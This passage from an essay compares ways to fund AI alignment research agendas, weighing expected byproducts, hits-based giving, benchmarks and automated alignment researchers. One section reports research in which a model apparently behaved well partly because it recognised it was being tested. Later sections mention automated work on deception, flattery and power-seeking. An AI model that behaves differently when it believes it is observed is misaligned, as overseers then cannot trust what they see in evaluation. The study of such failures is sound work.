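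Expected byproducts can change the ranking only if they differ between agendas, and funders are bad at estimating those differences. Even in the NIH data, a grant's features only weakly predicted its spillover. When forecasts are weak, it is sensible to move each estimate towards the average. For estimates of 1 and 2, the average is 1.5, and a funder who trusts only a fifth of the difference would use 1.4 and 1.6. Agenda A then leads by 3.4 to 3.1, even with no discount for what others would have found. Estimates for the main goals should also move towards the average, but probably by less, since reviewers can at least read the plan.

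### Paying for the byproduct directly

The funder has a third option, which is to spend the same money on the byproduct itself, as critics of NASA's spinoff claims recommend.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recommended a similar comparison for all applied research. In the second of his two essays in the National Institutes of Health's *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, he imagines a budget of $200 million a year to slow population growth in India. He argues that fertility research should compete for that money with handing out existing contraceptives, not with research on the genetic code. By the same reasoning, a funder who values truth probes because they might catch factual errors should compare them with other ways of catching such errors.

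Suppose direct spending would produce 4 units of B's byproducts, twice as many as B does. After the 60% discount, those units are worth 1.6, less than either agenda's total, because both agendas also have a chance of reaching their main goals. But if B's main goal were nearly hopeless and worth only 0.1, B's total would fall to 0.9, and direct spending would be the better choice. Direct spending therefore compares best with agendas that depend most on byproducts for their justification.

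A funder can fund a byproduct directly only if someone can name it in advance. Nobody at Yale could have asked for money to develop nitrogen mustard as a cancer drug before noticing what it did to white blood cells. But a funder who can't name a byproduct will also struggle to say why one agenda should produce more of them than another. The main exception is work that produces tools many different people could use, such as the purified viruses from the cancer virus programme. A funder can reasonably expect shared tools to have more unplanned uses than a specialised theory, even without knowing what those uses will be.

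### Weinberg's case against waiting for fallout

In *Criteria for scientific choice* (first published in 1963), Weinberg (1964) thought most useful technology came from research with a fairly direct connection to it. He accepted that the laser was an exception, but considered "waiting for fallout from an entirely different field" an overrated way to solve technological problems.

He proposed two sets of criteria for funding a field. The internal criteria are whether the field is ready for progress and whether its scientists are good. The external criteria are its value to technology, to society and to neighbouring sciences. He thought the external criteria mattered more, because a panel of specialists will nearly always find its own subject important. He wrote that on such panels "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same", and he wanted them to include scientists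 from neighbouring fields.

Weinberg's criterion of value to neighbouring sciences counts spillovers that experts can foresee. He gave molecular biology an A+ on it because genetics, microbiology and other fields needed its results. He marked high-energy physics down because few other scientists needed its discoveries. In alignment, this criterion would favour work that several other agendas depend on, such as a reliable way to tell whether a model is lying.

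Weinberg himself saw the main difficulty, which is that scientists often don't recognise how one field bears on another until long after a discovery. For example, nobody guessed at first that nuclear magnetic resonance would help chemists work out the structure of molecules. He therefore exempted small science, and was happy for society to support good research with no foreseeable use as long as it was cheap.

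A few months later, in *Two Open Letters*, Weinberg and Victor Weisskopf, who ran the European physics laboratory CERN, debated the low mark for high-energy physics. Weisskopf argued that relativity also had little bearing on most other research, but that its insight into space and time would have justified even more money than high-energy physics was getting. Weinberg replied that relativity had been cheap, and that he had "no argument at all about cheap discoveries".

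No method available in 1964, including Weinberg's, would have predicted that Tim Berners-Lee would invent the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989. Weinberg's more confident forecasts had problems too. He thought that a tenth of the effort going into human spaceflight could produce, within 10 or 15 years, reactors able to use the world's uranium and thorium almost without limit. Reactors of this kind still supply very little of the world's electricity, and Weinberg admitted that he was biased in favour of nuclear energy.

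Most alignment projects cost much less than a particle accelerator, but a low budget alone does not qualify them for Weinberg's exemption for small projects. He complained that high-energy physics was expensive "not so much in money as in highly qualified people". Alignment has the same shortage, so a project that occupies five of the few hundred people able to do the work is not really small, even if it costs little.

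### The case against ambitious goals

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman take almost the opposite view in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that the steps towards a great discovery seldom look like the discovery, so people who judge each step by how close it seems to the goal will discard the ones they need. The current that Edison observed crossing the vacuum in a light bulb eventually led to the vacuum tubes in early computers, but nobody in the 1880s would have counted it as progress towards a computer.

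They had tested a version of this idea on programs that steer a simulated robot through a maze. When they selected programs for getting close to the exit, the robot tended to get stuck in dead ends near it. When they selected programs only for reaching places that earlier programs hadn't, the robot reached the exit far more often.

A computer can try thousands of routes through a maze and recognise the exit immediately, but an alignment funder can fund far fewer attempts and may not recognise a solution. Searching for novelty could therefore use up the available time. Stanley and Lehman's argument also does little to justify a failed alignment agenda, because such an agenda has the kind of ambitious objective they distrust. They argue for paying people to follow whatever they find interesting. The NIH evidence on targeted calls also doesn't suggest that having a goal hinders byproducts.

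### Betting on rare successes

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, described its approach as "hits-based giving", which accepts that most grants may fail as long as a few succeed enormously. If nine grants out of ten achieve nothing and the tenth is worth 100 times its cost, the average grant still returns ten times its cost. A foundation is well placed to take such risks because it doesn't have to win elections or show a profit every year.

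The possibility of a very large success is a good reason to fund an alignment agenda with a small chance of succeeding, but this reasoning concerns the agenda's main goal. Open Philanthropy's examples of such successes included the contraceptive pill and the Green Revolution in farming, and in both cases the donors got the result they were funding. To apply the same reasoning to byproducts, a funder would need some reason to think that one agenda is more likely than another to produce an enormous one. Otherwise the possibility counts equally for every agenda and doesn't help the funder choose between them. A small funder's portfolio of 20 projects will also usually produce no very large byproduct.

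### Productive mistakes

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi applies the idea of useful failure to his own field in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). He says he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal but wants more work on many of them. He took the phrase "productive mistakes" from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes in the right direction. Shimi's historical examples include Copernicus, whose model at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old one.

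Shimi goes through several agendas, giving his doubts about each and what he thinks it has contributed anyway. One is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Shimi disagreed with its original framing and with every solution proposed alongside it. But he thought the problem had been productive because other researchers had to solve it or explain why it was impossible or beside the point, as logicians had to do with Hilbert's questions.

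Most of the benefits Shimi describes are benefits to alignment, so the model should count them towards the main goal, since they raise the chance that some other agenda will succeed. Suppose solving alignment is worth 100 units and an agenda has a 1% chance of solving it, which gives an expected value of 1 unit. The agenda also has a 20% chance of producing a tool that would raise another agenda's chance from 5% to 10%. The tool adds 0.2 × 0.05 × 100, or 1 unit, which doubles the agenda's value. This is a much stronger defence of the agenda than possible products outside the field, because the funder already wants alignment to succeed and can ask the people running the other agenda whether they would use the tool.

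Shimi considers the objection that science built on mistakes is too slow. In 2022 he thought the field might have only 5 to 15 years. He answers that researchers should study what has slowed science down and remove it. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether they can do so in time. He responds to the complaint that this work avoids the real problem by arguing that every current proposal fails, so the field needs better tools for attacking the problem.

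His examples from history all worked out, and he concedes that most strange ideas will be "garbage". That makes it hard to recognise a productive mistake while it is happening. A funder could still borrow his method and ask applicants what would remain useful if their central assumption proved false.

### Research that benchmarks miss

A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare AI systems by score. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, including Lehman (2026), argue in *Position* that AI researchers rely on benchmarks so heavily that ideas with no immediate effect on scores don't survive long enough to become useful. They call this loss an "exaptation tax". In biology, *exaptation* is the reuse of a trait that evolved for something else. Small bones in the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw.

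One of their cases is the neural network, the technology behind modern AI. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a rival method did better on benchmarks, and most researchers switched to it. Neural networks took over later, when faster chips and more data became available, but only because a few people had kept working on them. Manufacturers had designed those chips for computer graphics.

Lotfi and colleagues think the problem is worse in alignment. The question of whether a photograph contains a bird has a right answer, and decades of experience suggest that better scores on such questions mean better systems. People don't agree on what it means for a system to be aligned, so nobody has been able to check that alignment benchmarks measure the right thing. If researchers settle on a bad measure early, they may make rapid progress towards something other than alignment.

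They also respond to the objection that their claim can't be tested because nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. They concede that they can't identify particular losses, but compare the situation to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove important. Another objection is that RLHF succeeded because researchers could measure it. They reply that they want good measurements, and oppose only letting scores decide what survives before anyone has checked them.

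Their examples share a familiar weakness: they include only ideas that eventually succeeded. One of them, the attention mechanism, also suggests that benchmarks and exaptation can coexist. Attention is now part of nearly every language model, and it came from research on machine translation, where benchmark scores had guided the field for years. Their claim that being wrong would cause only "some inefficiency" also understates the risk for a field this small. If a tenth of 300 researchers spent a year on protected work that led nowhere, alignment would lose 30 researcher-years.

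Even if Lotfi and colleagues are right, a funder still doesn't know which low-scoring agenda has hidden value. Their argument therefore supports setting aside part of the budget, but not moving any particular agenda up the ranking. They propose roughly such a set-aside, with time-limited funding, later checks on the results, and some random selection among proposals that are good enough.

### Measurable steps towards safety

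Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a different conclusion about uncertain research. The team studies the internal workings of AI models and had hoped to reverse-engineer them in detail, but in December 2025 it announced that it had changed course. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are tests researchers can run now that stand in for the real goal. It also recommends trying simple methods first and inventing complicated ones only when those fail.

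Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to trust. Researchers used activation steering, a simple technique that adds or subtracts a pattern in the model's internal activity, to subtract the pattern for test awareness. This raised the model's misalignment score from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of DeepMind's argument.

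Proxy tasks also let a funder revise p as the work goes on. If an agenda makes no progress on a well-chosen task for a year, the funder can move the money, whereas someone waiting for byproducts can always say they haven't appeared yet.

Researchers may improve the proxy without improving what it stands for. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the new approach but objects that DeepMind gives researchers no way to notice when this happens. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects more broadly that the most important breakthroughs almost never come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out.

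Newton could test his theory against the orbits of the planets long before anyone used it to build a machine. Researchers can get regular feedback on whether an idea is right without knowing what it will be good for. A funder could therefore demand measurable progress from a speculative agenda without demanding a full account of how it will be used.

### Automated researchers and named failures

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves, which changes the resources needed to work on a problem directly. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix,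 including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests.

Five automated researchers worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score, and all of them could see one another's results. A separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues also kept one safety benchmark hidden to check whether the improvements were real.

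For each of the ten failures, the best-scoring method improved the score on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

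This comparison favours the machines because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated its score. But an automated researcher cost only about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, while the people earned $150 an hour. Five automated researchers working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

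If these results hold up, they weaken the case for waiting for byproducts. Direct work on a known failure would take fewer resources, which improves the third option in the model. An automated researcher might also soon find the fixes that byproducts would have provided, so a larger share of byproducts would have come anyway. An agenda whose main expected byproduct is a better way to stop models flattering people now looks much less attractive.

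The same reasoning does not extend to unnoticed failures, because the automated researchers needed a benchmark to improve, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may not have one. The automated researchers also mostly used familiar ideas. For flattery, 98% of their methods followed the same basic approach from the existing literature. When two more automated researchers had to propose methods that another model judged novel, they scored as well or better on the target benchmarks. In open-ended tests, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery. Automated researchers can therefore explore more widely when asked, but the results are unpredictable.

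Automated researchers could still make it cheaper to investigate surprising results that other people find. Suppose 2% of odd results lead to something worth £500,000, so following one up is worth £10,000 on average. If each follow-up takes £15,000 of a researcher's time, a laboratory would sensibly ignore them all. If automated researchers cut the cost to £2,000, it should follow up every one. Science would then lose less of what Merton called serendipity, and B would rise for any agenda that produces many odd results.

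Chen and colleagues did not test this, and their setup shows why it may not happen automatically. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by around 10 points or more for five. Each fall was small enough to pass the automatic check, but all ten would rarely fall by chance. An automated researcher working on a single failure would have seen only that its method had passed. Someone has to compare the results across methods, decide that a pattern is worth explaining, and turn it into a question a machine can work on.

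Emergent misalignment is an example of how this division of labour might work. Automated researchers would probably not have asked Betley's incidental question, but they could do much of the follow-up work. Discovering a new failure is therefore more valuable than before, because automated researchers can search cheaply for remedies as soon as someone has built a good test for the failure. Failures that appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days would still be expensive to study, because testing each attempted remedy would also take days.
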